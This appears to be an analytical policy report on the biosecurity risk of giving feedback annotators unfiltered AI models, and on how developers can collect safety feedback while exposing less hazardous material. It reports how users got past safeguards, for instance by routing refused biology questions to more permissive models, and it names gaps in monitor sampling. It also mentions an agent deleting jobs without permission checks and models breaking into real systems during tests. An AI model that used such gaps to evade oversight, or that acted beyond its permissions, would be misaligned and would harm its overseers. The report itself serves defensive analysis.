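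| Enough time with it | Many paid hours, but the project often sets the subject |
| Correct answers | Fewer refusals and blocks, but the answers may still be wrong |
| Materials | Almost nothing |
| Laboratory skill | A model can explain a technique or a failure, but the person still has to do the work |

The chance of harm is roughly the product of these probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links hold:

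P(harm) = P(intent) × P(access) × P(time) × P(correct answers) × P(materials and skill)

Suppose a determined person with access and time has a 40% chance of getting correct answers, and then a one-in-1,000 chance of completing the laboratory work. The overall chance of success is one in 2,500. If an unfiltered platform raises the chance of getting correct answers to 80%, the overall chance doubles to one in 1,250. Nearly every attempt would still fail, mostly because of the laboratory work.

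### OpenAI's study with GPT-4

The first large trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4, which was much weaker than today's models. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the trial, which had 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone had up to five hours to answer five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists at the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions, then graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

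On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and the model did not save participants any time. But with 100 people, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also warned that ordinary significance tests guard against false alarms, but missing a real danger could be far worse.

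The 25 experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. A text search found a refusal or a technical error in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology, because their model didn't refuse, or both. A third group, made up of experts with the standard GPT-4, would have separated these explanations. It would also have measured how much an annotator gains from a model without refusals, which the later trials don't measure either.

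OpenAI accepted only participants who were US citizens or permanent residents and who had passed a criminal background check, signed a confidentiality agreement and completed training on handling sensitive information. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. Each question concerned a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. OpenAI also limited the number of participants, partly so that fewer people would learn the material.

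Those precautions covered 25 people using a non-refusing model that turned out to give at most a mild uplift. The roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms used much stronger models after whatever checks their vendors had made. The difference in care is striking, even though the stronger models still refused some requests and most of the people using them had no reason to ask about weapons.

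### Anthropic's planning trials

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved and counted critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail.

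Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical failures. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. It released Opus 4 with blocking classifiers, but its feedback platforms lacked them for the next eleven months. When that gap began, the company already had evidence of uplift from a model without safeguards.

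Anthropic acknowledges that having a written plan is not the same as having a weapon. In 2024 it also ran a small laboratory trial in which some participants had Claude and others had only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well. The trial had only eight participants and tested fairly basic procedures, so it is weak evidence about uplift. It did give Anthropic some reason to doubt that inexperience would stop a beginner.

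### Novices at a computer

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on difficult written and programming problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could choose among several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later on, Claude Opus 4.

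Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, novices without them 10.4%, and experts 31.0%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices' lead over them may partly reflect extra time. Models made no significant difference on one long virology task, probably because every participant received the key scientific paper at the start.

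The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. The novices evidently weren't making full use of the models. Annotators might do better because they spend their days writing prompts and comparing answers, but there is no direct evidence of this, and in 2024 OpenAI found no link between participants' earlier use of chatbots and their scores.

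This study is closer to annotation work than the others. Scale AI, the data vendor that owns Outlier, ran it with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly staff, and some participants had already worked on testing models.

It also bears on how much an annotator gains over a public user. The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. They inferred this mostly from what people wrote about their work, so some may have met refusals without mentioning them. Still, if public models in mid-2025 rarely blocked such questions, an annotator with an unfiltered model had only a small advantage on them. Anthropic has since restricted biology much more broadly in its public models, so an annotator who escapes those restrictions now gains more than one did in 2025.

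### Novices in a laboratory

The other February study tested whether on-screen advice helps people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without models for eight weeks. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no biology instruction or human help. The models ran without safety classifiers, as they did on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

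Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

The partial results are more favourable to the models. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the central tasks, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

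One explanation for the low completion rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily put into words. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) traced many of the failures to wrong advice from the models. The paper re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations from a task that began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely at a computer.

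The original study recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. This suggests that most of the failures happened at the bench, but many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests.

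According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they answer badly written questions better. The trial is therefore poor evidence about current models, but much better evidence about the models that annotators used in the first months of Anthropic's gap, which date from the same summer as the trial.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, also doubt that inexperience gives much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. This is expert judgement rather than a trial result. Hong and colleagues' figures only partly support it, because more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells but hardly anyone finished the whole sequence.

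### From the trials to annotation work

Participants in these trials worked towards one goal for hours, days or weeks. An annotator usually moves between unrelated tasks that somebody else chose, and Anthropic found that most conversations on its platforms were short. Someone who rates two answers about tax law learns nothing about pathogens, however weak the model's safeguards are, so all of these trials overstate the danger of that kind of work.

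Annotators with open-ended access, by contrast, can choose the subject and return to it. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 each if they attended every session. People on Anthropic's feedback platforms averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over eleven months. An annotator could therefore have sent as many prompts as a trial participant in about a third of an average workload, although this would have looked odd to anyone who checked if the project was about something else.

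An annotator also doesn't need to do all their research on the platform. Most of the knowledge behind a dangerous project is ordinary biology, which a public chatbot will explain, so a careful person could use the unfiltered model only for the few questions that other models refuse.

The trials could understate the danger in other ways. Their participants had no wish to build a weapon, and a person who did might persist for years. The two studies from 2026 used released models, whereas some annotators see new ones early. Claude went from below expert level to well above it on the virology test within a year, so even a few months of early access could matter. However, the laboratory trial could also overstate the danger, because it supplied equipment and materials that an annotator would have to find.

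### People who have sought biological help

The trials can't measure how many people want this kind of help. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives some evidence. The company believes the report contains the first public account by any private company of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and none of the cases involves an annotator.

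In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was planned for a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and changed the software to send biology questions Claude would refuse to more permissive models from other companies.

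In that arrangement, these scientists used each model only for the questions it would answer. They found a substitute for Claude without using an annotation platform, which weakens the case that such a platform gives unique access, although the substitute may have been less capable.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited and mostly clerical help.

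This is the most direct evidence of how much a missing classifier could matter. On a platform without one, the same person could have asked a stronger model the questions, and only the model's refusals could have prevented it from answering. The researcher's group probably also had samples of the virus, so the final steps, which stop most beginners, might not have stopped this person.

Classifiers did not block the other three cases. In one, a customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. In the other two, researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or to poisons. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep beginners away from known weapons, not to stop specialists doing research like this. An annotator would have gained little over an ordinary customer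 in these cases.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. So the report shows that skilled people will go to some trouble to get biological help from a model, but it gives no example of the lone attacker with few resources who features in Anthropic's assessment of known weapons. Such people may be very rare, better at hiding, or already deterred by the classifiers.

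### Hacking help

Someone who gets help with hacking can use it the same day, without materials or a laboratory. Anthropic's September report describes an intruder who started with one stolen developer token and took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The company says lone operators now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It says they did this with models weaker than Mythos Preview, which contractors and outsiders gained access to in April.

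The form of access matters more for hacking than for biology. These attackers let AI agents run commands directly on their victims' systems, while an annotator on a feedback platform would have to copy each command across by hand. A stolen API key removes that obstacle. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August risk report leaves hacking out of its core threats. Hacking may be less likely than a biological attack to kill millions, but it is by far the easier option for an annotator who wants to misuse a model.

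### The argument over marginal risk

In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is, in the words of the February report, the risk "over and above the risks posed by other AI developers' systems". Absolute risk is the level the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

People who think annotators add little risk can point out that hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder, and that those who do have other sources. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily study participants found detailed and dangerous material online. Since bioterrorism has remained rare, they concluded that the main obstacles were probably laboratory access and expertise, neither of which an annotation job provides.

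The opposing view is that one determined person with an unguarded frontier model could be enough. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims, so even a tiny probability of an attack may be too high. Anthropic also argues that a good model can diagnose why a procedure failed and suggest what to try next, which a website can't do. If so, the fact that written instructions are already public is less reassuring than it was in 2024.

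The two sides disagree mostly about numbers that nobody has measured. Let N be the number of people with access, i the share who want to cause mass deaths, u the amount by which access raises such a person's chance of success, and D the number of deaths if they succeed. Then:

Expected deaths = N × i × u × D

Suppose 50,000 people have annotator access, and a successful attack would kill a million. If one person in 100,000 has the intent to attack, and access adds one in 1,000 to that person's chance of success, the expected toll is 500 deaths. If one in 10 million has the intent and access adds one in 10,000, the expected toll is 0.5 deaths. Both sets of assumptions are defensible. The trials help estimate only the added chance of success, and they compare models with the internet rather than an annotator's model with the public's.

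The first view is more convincing for an annotator who rates fixed answers, or who has no laboratory training and used the models of mid-2025. It is weaker for a trained biologist with open-ended access to a new model and no classifier, because that person may lack only the answers. The second view also grows stronger each year as better models remove mistakes like those that held back the novices in the laboratory trial.

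Another weakness of the argument that attackers could find help elsewhere is that every developer can make it. If each developer leaves its annotation platforms unfiltered because an attacker could go to a competitor, they are all partly responsible for those alternatives existing. A developer that considers only marginal risk would miss this, which is a good reason to assess absolute risk as well.

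## What does feedback lose when annotators are kept from hazardous material?

A developer could avoid much of this risk by keeping hazardous biology and chemistry off its feedback platforms, but its models would then get less human feedback on the subjects where a bad answer could do the most harm.

A good answer to a borderline question may differ from a dangerous one by a single sentence, and someone has to read both and recognise that sentence to teach a model the difference. Rewarding every refusal doesn't solve the problem, because some refusals are wrong. Outlier, for example, counts it as a mistake if a model won't explain basic chemistry to a student.

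### Blocked answers get no ratings

A feedback platform might have a classifier that blocks all answers about laboratory work on one dangerous bacterium. Annotators might ask six questions about the bacterium.

| Question | Good response | Rating available? |
|---|---|---|
| How do restaurants keep it out of food? | Full answer | Yes |
| How do doctors treat an infection? | Full answer | Yes |
| What safety training do laboratory staff need? | Full answer | No, blocked |
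| Why do hospital laboratories sometimes fail to detect it? | General explanation | No, blocked |
| My culture keeps dying. What should I change? | General advice without specifics | No, blocked |
| How could I infect a crowd with it? | Refusal | Yes, from an example the developer prepared |

Two different rules fit all three ratings. One is to refuse any question that mentions a laboratory or an attack, which would turn away the safety trainer and the hospital technician. The other is to answer everything unless the user admits to wanting to hurt people. A model following the second rule would fully help anyone whose culture keeps dying, including someone growing the bacterium as a weapon.

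The ratings support neither rule over the other. Annotators made no choices on the three blocked questions, so the reward model can give any scores there without penalty, and the main model learns whatever those scores happen to reward.

The scores may still be accurate, because the reward model also learns from ratings on related subjects such as medicines and household chemicals. But the developer can't check this unless somebody rates answers to the blocked questions.

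A classifier on the public product would catch some of the resulting mistakes. Customers exempt from it, such as vaccine researchers, would have to rely on the model's training alone, and they presumably ask more of these questions than anyone else.

Ratings can also be missing for answers that annotators are allowed to see. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public safety dataset of 166,800 comparisons that 28 full-time crowdworkers helped build. The annotation guidelines class a question as unmarkable if it is "beyond the annotator's knowledge", for instance because it requires expert physics. This is better than making annotators guess, but it means the dataset covers technical questions least.

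### Generalists make mistakes in both directions

A generalist annotator could easily penalise a harmless answer about disinfecting a laboratory because it is full of alarming names, and approve a dangerous answer that reads like routine advice on storage temperatures. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 harmless questions to test whether models make the first mistake. Each one reuses the alarming words of a hazardous question but asks about defence, detection or emergency response.

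As models improve, generalists find it harder to judge their answers. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had specialists assess plans that non-experts wrote with an unreleased Amazon model. In 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, the specialists rated the instruction at or above the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD. A generalist is unlikely to find the one dangerous or mistaken step in an answer at that level.

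In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic were not sure that the crowdworkers asking for bomb or methamphetamine instructions knew enough to judge the replies. They also asked workers how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear signal in the results.

Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, points to what looks like a clear rating error in the attacks Anthropic published. The model gave instructions for a petrol bomb, but the exchange has a rating of 1, which Liu interprets as "rarely harmful". Liu warns that training on such labels could make a model less safe.

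The example is weaker than it looks. The rating recorded how successful the worker thought the attack had been, and the instructions were partly garbled, so the worker may have meant that the instructions wouldn't work. The exchange also came from the smallest plain model, whose comparisons Anthropic didn't use to train its scoring model. The rating could still mislead anyone else who trains a model on the published ratings. Only someone who knows about incendiary weapons could decide whether the worker was wrong.

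The damage from bad labels depends on whether the mistakes are random. If annotators pick the safer of two answers with probability p, the reward model matches them best when the gap between its scores is:

s(safer) − s(more dangerous) = ln(p / (1 − p))

When annotators are right 95% of the time, the gap is 2.9. At 70% it shrinks to 0.8, so training still favours the safer answer, but more weakly. If most annotators make the same mistake and only 40% choose correctly, the gap is −0.4 and training favours the dangerous answer. Careless clicking mostly shrinks the gap, but shared ignorance can make it negative, and collecting more ratings from the same people won't correct that.

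### How well raters agree

Agreement between raters is the usual evidence of label quality. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two people give the same label, but some of that agreement is luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people each call half the answers harmful at random, they will agree 50% of the time. Observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) are related measures, and 1 means perfect agreement on both.

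| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | The attacker and three reviewers | Success of attacks, on a five-point scale | κ = 0.32 |
| The same study | The three reviewers only | Success of attacks, yes or no | κ = 0.55 |
| Ji and colleagues, 2024 | Crowdworkers, project staff and GPT-4 | Safety of answers | 82.3% to 88.2%, not corrected for chance |
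| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Three PhD candidates | Overall harm of hazardous science answers | α = 0.568 |
| The same study | The same three people | Whether someone could carry out the instructions | α = 0.811 |

The first two studies are old and used models that are now obsolete. Human raters have changed less than the models, but the answers they judge have become longer and more technical. The 2022 figures come from 1,000 conversations, and probably few of them involved advanced science.

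The agreement reported in PKU-SafeRLHF is probably inflated, because annotators saw GPT-4's recommended label and its reasons before deciding. Anyone who accepted the suggestion agreed with GPT-4, and any two people who accepted it agreed with each other. Ji and colleagues introduced the suggestions because annotators on an earlier project had been inconsistent even after extensive training.

The 2026 results suggest that expertise helps only if raters get a precise question. Li and colleagues asked three PhD candidates to judge answers to 173 high-risk questions, and their scores for overall harm agreed only moderately. The researchers attribute this to asking about overall harm. One answer might give workable steps towards something minor, while another describes a terrible weapon without saying how to build it, and each rater weighed these problems differently. When the raters scored the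 workability of the steps separately from how far the answer went beyond public knowledge, agreement (alpha) rose to 0.811 and 0.768.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, also found close agreement among three chemical and biological specialists. The ICC was 0.91 for how well models resisted attempts to extract dangerous answers, and 0.85 for how usable the answers were. An AI judge ranked the cases in roughly the same order as the specialists, but on a 100-point scale its scores were too high by 23.8 points for resistance and 18.4 for usability. It therefore made both the models' safety and the danger of their answers look greater than they were. A developer that replaced its specialists with this judge would need to correct for both errors.

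No published study appears to have had experts and lay people rate the same CBRN answers. The nearest comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), used general texts. Experts agreed with one another on 93% of easy texts and 60% of hard ones. Attentive non-experts agreed about as often on the easy texts and also agreed less on the hard ones. Crowdworkers agreed less than both other groups on easy texts, and their agreement was also low on hard ones.

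Some of the trouble with crowd ratings may therefore come from inattention, which a vendor could reduce with better pay and more time per task. An attentive person can work out the meaning of a general text by reading it closely, but can't tell whether a chemical procedure would succeed without knowing the chemistry.

High agreement among annotators also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Three generalists might all mark a harmless answer about anthrax vaccines as dangerous because it contains the word "anthrax".

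### Instructions that explain the danger also spread it

An annotator can only apply a rule that someone has explained. A vague rule such as "mark down dangerous biology" leaves the annotator to guess what counts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes an early OpenAI instruction asking annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Some annotators might apply company policy, and others their own view of harm or the public's. Coyne thinks such confusion may partly explain the low agreement between annotators in published work.

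*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) similarly attributes disagreement over safety labels to slips, unclear policies and differences in values. Its examples include labels from AI annotators, so replacing people with models doesn't remove the problem. Training can reduce slips and clearer wording can fix an unclear policy, but in a hazardous domain that wording may itself be dangerous.

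For each question in SciHazard, a model writes a ten-item checklist of what a workable answer would have to contain and marks the steps without which the procedure would fail. An answer that misses one of those steps gets a low score for workability. A rater with this checklist could judge an answer much more reliably, but an attacker could also use it to learn what information they need.

A developer could not expect thousands of annotators to keep such a list secret, since Scale AI's and OpenAI's project instructions reached journalists. A leaked guide to the missing steps in a weapons procedure would do far more harm than those documents, even if no annotator ever got a dangerous answer from the model.

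Developers can avoid some of this by writing rules about the form of an answer. An instruction to mark down exact quantities, for example, reveals nothing hazardous, but annotators following it would also mark down a correct answer about the dose of a medicine. Annotators will make more mistakes as the instructions become safer to share.

### Why a few experts are better than many raters

Developers often want feedback from a large and varied group of people. Whether that makes sense depends on why they are asking. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: copying the developer's judgement, supplying evidence about some fact, and deciding a question on the public's behalf.

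For political controversies, Coyne recommends treating annotators as stand-ins for the public. A representative group then has a claim to decide what the model should do, and disagreement within the group is itself a finding. For factual questions, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, annotators' answers matter only as evidence. Coyne says a developer should then choose people with relevant knowledge and may exclude everyone else.

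Whether an answer would help someone produce a nerve agent is a question of fact, so a majority vote among people who don't know the chemistry doesn't settle it. Copying the developer's judgement works no better unless the developer employs someone with the right expertise.

Adding raters improves a majority verdict only if the raters tend to be right, and can make it worse if they don't. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of judging an answer correctly, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. A majority of three experts who are each right 90% of the time is right 97% of the time. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the contrast.

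The public can still help decide how much useful science a model should withhold to make an attack slightly less likely, because that is a question of values. A representative group could discuss where to draw the line using general descriptions of the risks and benefits, and experts would then judge which answers fall on each side. This fits Coyne's advice to collect different kinds of judgement separately, and it would let thousands of people influence the policy without any of them seeing a dangerous answer.

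Restricting the work to experts also has drawbacks. A small group has its own blind spots, and the work is labor-intensive. Each answer in SciHazard took an average of 1.47 hours to rate, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. Amazon's study used 67 specialists, and four to six of them graded each plan. An adjudicator stepped in when the scores differed too much, for instance by three points or more on an 11-point scale. Gupta and colleagues call the cost and difficulty of scaling this work significant constraints.

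### Experts who cannot share what they know

Some of the people best able to judge answers cannot legally explain their judgements. A nuclear weapons designer could recognise a dangerous answer at once, but the reason might be classified. Under US export controls, explaining certain technical information to a foreign national can also count as an export, even inside the United States. An international annotation workforce therefore could not receive some explanations, even if every member were trustworthy.

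Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, shows one way around this. The agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). People with the necessary clearances could therefore question the model without passing secrets to the company.

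After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was classified at a level that allowed the company to read it. Anthropic turned it into a classifier and generated harmful and benign test prompts. The agency checked whether the classifier's labels were right, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

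Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA didn't have to reveal classified knowledge and Anthropic didn't have to hand over customers' conversations. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports the first figure as a miss rate of 5.2%. Of all the labels, 96.2% were correct, which implies that a little under three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. With no false alarms among 80 benign prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level, so the test couldn't show that false alarms would be rare in ordinary use.

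Once Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons during a period of news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as talk about current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

This is good evidence that a developer can use secret expertise without learning the secrets. But Anthropic found that real conversations often fall into grey areas that artificial prompts don't capture well, and those are the cases where feedback is most valuable. The company also had no obvious way to discover a danger that the agency had left off its list.

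The arrangement would be harder to extend from training a classifier to training the model itself. A classifier only has to separate concerning conversations from benign ones. To improve the model's answers, a cleared expert would have to compare two partly useful replies and choose the one that stops in the right place. Together, many such choices could reveal where the secret line is, even if the expert never explained any of them.

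### How much of the feedback is at stake

Most feedback has nothing to do with weapons, so a developer might conclude that it would lose almost nothing by imposing broad restrictions. The evidence on volume supports this. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations "rare but high-stakes", and its scan of the unfiltered platforms flagged only a tiny share of the traffic for harmful biology. In the 2022 study, even people trying to make a model misbehave mostly chose other subjects. Reviewers tagged a sample of the attacks and found that the most common themes included discrimination, hate speech and bullying, while terrorism was among the less common.

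The objection is right for most annotators. Someone who rates advice on basil plants or tax returns loses nothing if the platform blocks questions about pathogens. The loss is concentrated in a small part of the data, so an average across all of it would hide the loss.

If a dataset of a million comparisons includes 500 about borderline biology, removing those 500 takes away only 0.05% of the data but all of the direct evidence on that subject. If the reward model's accuracy on such questions then falls from 90% to 60%, its accuracy across the full million falls by 0.015 percentage points, too small a drop for a developer to notice from the overall figure alone.

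How much feedback is lost also depends on how broad the restriction is. Filtering out weapons questions removes few useful ratings, but filtering out most advanced biology also removes feedback on vaccines, diagnostics and laboratory safety. A model's mistakes on those subjects would mainly hurt legitimate scientists, who far outnumber attackers.

Broad restrictions could also prevent annotators from discovering dangers nobody had thought to list. But generalists may not be very good at finding technical dangers. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming, and they thought more domain experts might have made some.

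So developers have good reason to keep hazardous material away from nearly all annotators, but not from everyone. If three experts each spent 1.47 hours on each answer in the 500 borderline comparisons, the work would take about 4,400 hours, or eleven weeks for a team of ten. A large developer could manage that, although it would have to repeat some of the work for each new model because the experts need to judge that model's own answers.

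## How can developers collect feedback while exposing less?

Hardly any annotators need a model with fewer protections than the public gets, so the easiest way to reduce exposure is to give annotators a model with the same protections. The developer then needs another source of feedback on the few subjects its classifiers block.

### Safeguards on the feedback platform

A platform can run a blocking classifier by default and switch it off only for someone with an exemption. On Anthropic's platforms, one internal flag removed the classifiers from all traffic. A safer system would check for an exemption every time an annotator opened a model. The exemption would name the annotator, project, model and subjects it covers, and it would expire when the project ends. Without a valid exemption, the classifier would stay on, so a mistaken setting would block too much and annotators would complain.

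Expiry dates matter because settings can stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. The agent that deleted jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive clusters was running without permission checks, and ai.rud.is attributes this to old instructions that nobody had revisited.

Default classifiers would block little feedback overall. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers that refused 0.05% of customer traffic. If it had blocked the same share of the 133 million exchanges on the feedback platforms, annotators would have lost about 66,500 exchanges in eleven months, or one to two per annotator. The classifiers of May 2025 probably blocked a larger share. Most of the lost exchanges would have been about biology, where feedback is already scarce.

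Logging needs its own switch, so that turning off blocking doesn't also hide what annotators ask. The developer also needs an alarm for silence. Anthropic's later scan flagged about 3.6 transcripts a day. If flags arrive independently at that rate, the chance of a day with none is:

P(no flags in a day) = e^(−3.6) ≈ 3%

The chance of three such days in a row is about 0.002%, so a reviewer who knew the normal rate would have noticed the problem within a week. But Anthropic had no normal rate, because the gap began when it first deployed the classifiers. An hourly automatic test with a harmless prompt would work from the first day. thezvi wants something similar for the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, so that nobody can turn it off without "a big neon sign and loud alarm".

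Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen or shared login stays useful. Keys that lasted an hour would have expired more than 300 times during the two weeks when contractors could reach Mythos Preview. But the contractors might have exploited the same platform flaw again to get new ones. A key that opened only the model assigned to their project would have helped more. Neither restriction reduces the feedback developers can collect.

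Reviewing transcripts afterwards doesn't reduce the feedback developers collect either, and it has become cheaper. In the method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so it has to write only a few more words. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

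False alarms would be manageable. If the feedback platforms produced 13 million transcripts in eleven months, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 130,000 mistaken flags. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 4,300 hours, or the work of two to three full-time reviewers. Reviewers could also start with the conversations that Claude marked as most urgent.

Checking only a sample of exchanges takes even less work but can easily miss someone who asks only a few dangerous questions. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor Anthropic uses on its own AI agents covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. A developer that sampled annotators' exchanges at the 25% rate would have a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one of 20 dangerous ones, but at 0.2% the chance would be 4%. The hacking incidents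 that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

thezvi argues that monitoring should never leave a category of activity completely unchecked, however harmless it seems, and suggests a small random sample of everything. This would suit annotation platforms, where a project about cooking is a good place to hide questions about pathogens. thezvi also points out the cost of filtering out false alarms too aggressively. The second stage of Anthropic's agent monitoring reduced them about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

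A developer can also show annotators less of what a model writes. On Fable 5, a smaller model paraphrases some of the text Claude writes between tool calls, which makes the transcripts less useful for distillation. ai.rud.is reports that when Anthropic trained other models on production transcripts to measure its distillation defences, the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. An annotator shown only a paraphrase could not give reliable feedback on the original wording.

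Apart from the end of the gap and the closing of the contractors' route to the API key, neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is describes any changes Anthropic made to its feedback platforms after April 2026, such as new rules for exemptions, separate logging or narrower credentials. Anthropic announced security changes on 31 August, but these followed incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests.

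Even with all these safeguards, an annotator could try to jailbreak the model, as any customer can. Reviewers might catch the attempt only after the annotator had read the answer. But the annotator would have little advantage over the public, apart from early access to new models.

### A small group with unguarded models

Some feedback requires an unguarded model, because somebody has to judge the answers that a classifier would block. In a tiered system, generalists use guarded models and a small group of vetted specialists uses unguarded ones under supervision.

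When the classifier blocks a generalist's question, the platform can save it for a specialist and give the generalist another task. The specialist later puts the question to the unguarded model and rates its answers. The developer still learns what generalists think to ask, without letting them see the answers.

Specialists could not rate everything, though. Li and colleagues reported 1.47 hours per answer for hazardous science questions. At that rate, rating one answer to each of 66,500 blocked questions would take nearly 98,000 hours, about a year's work for 50 people. The developer would have to pick a sample, preferably of questions unlike those that specialists have already rated.

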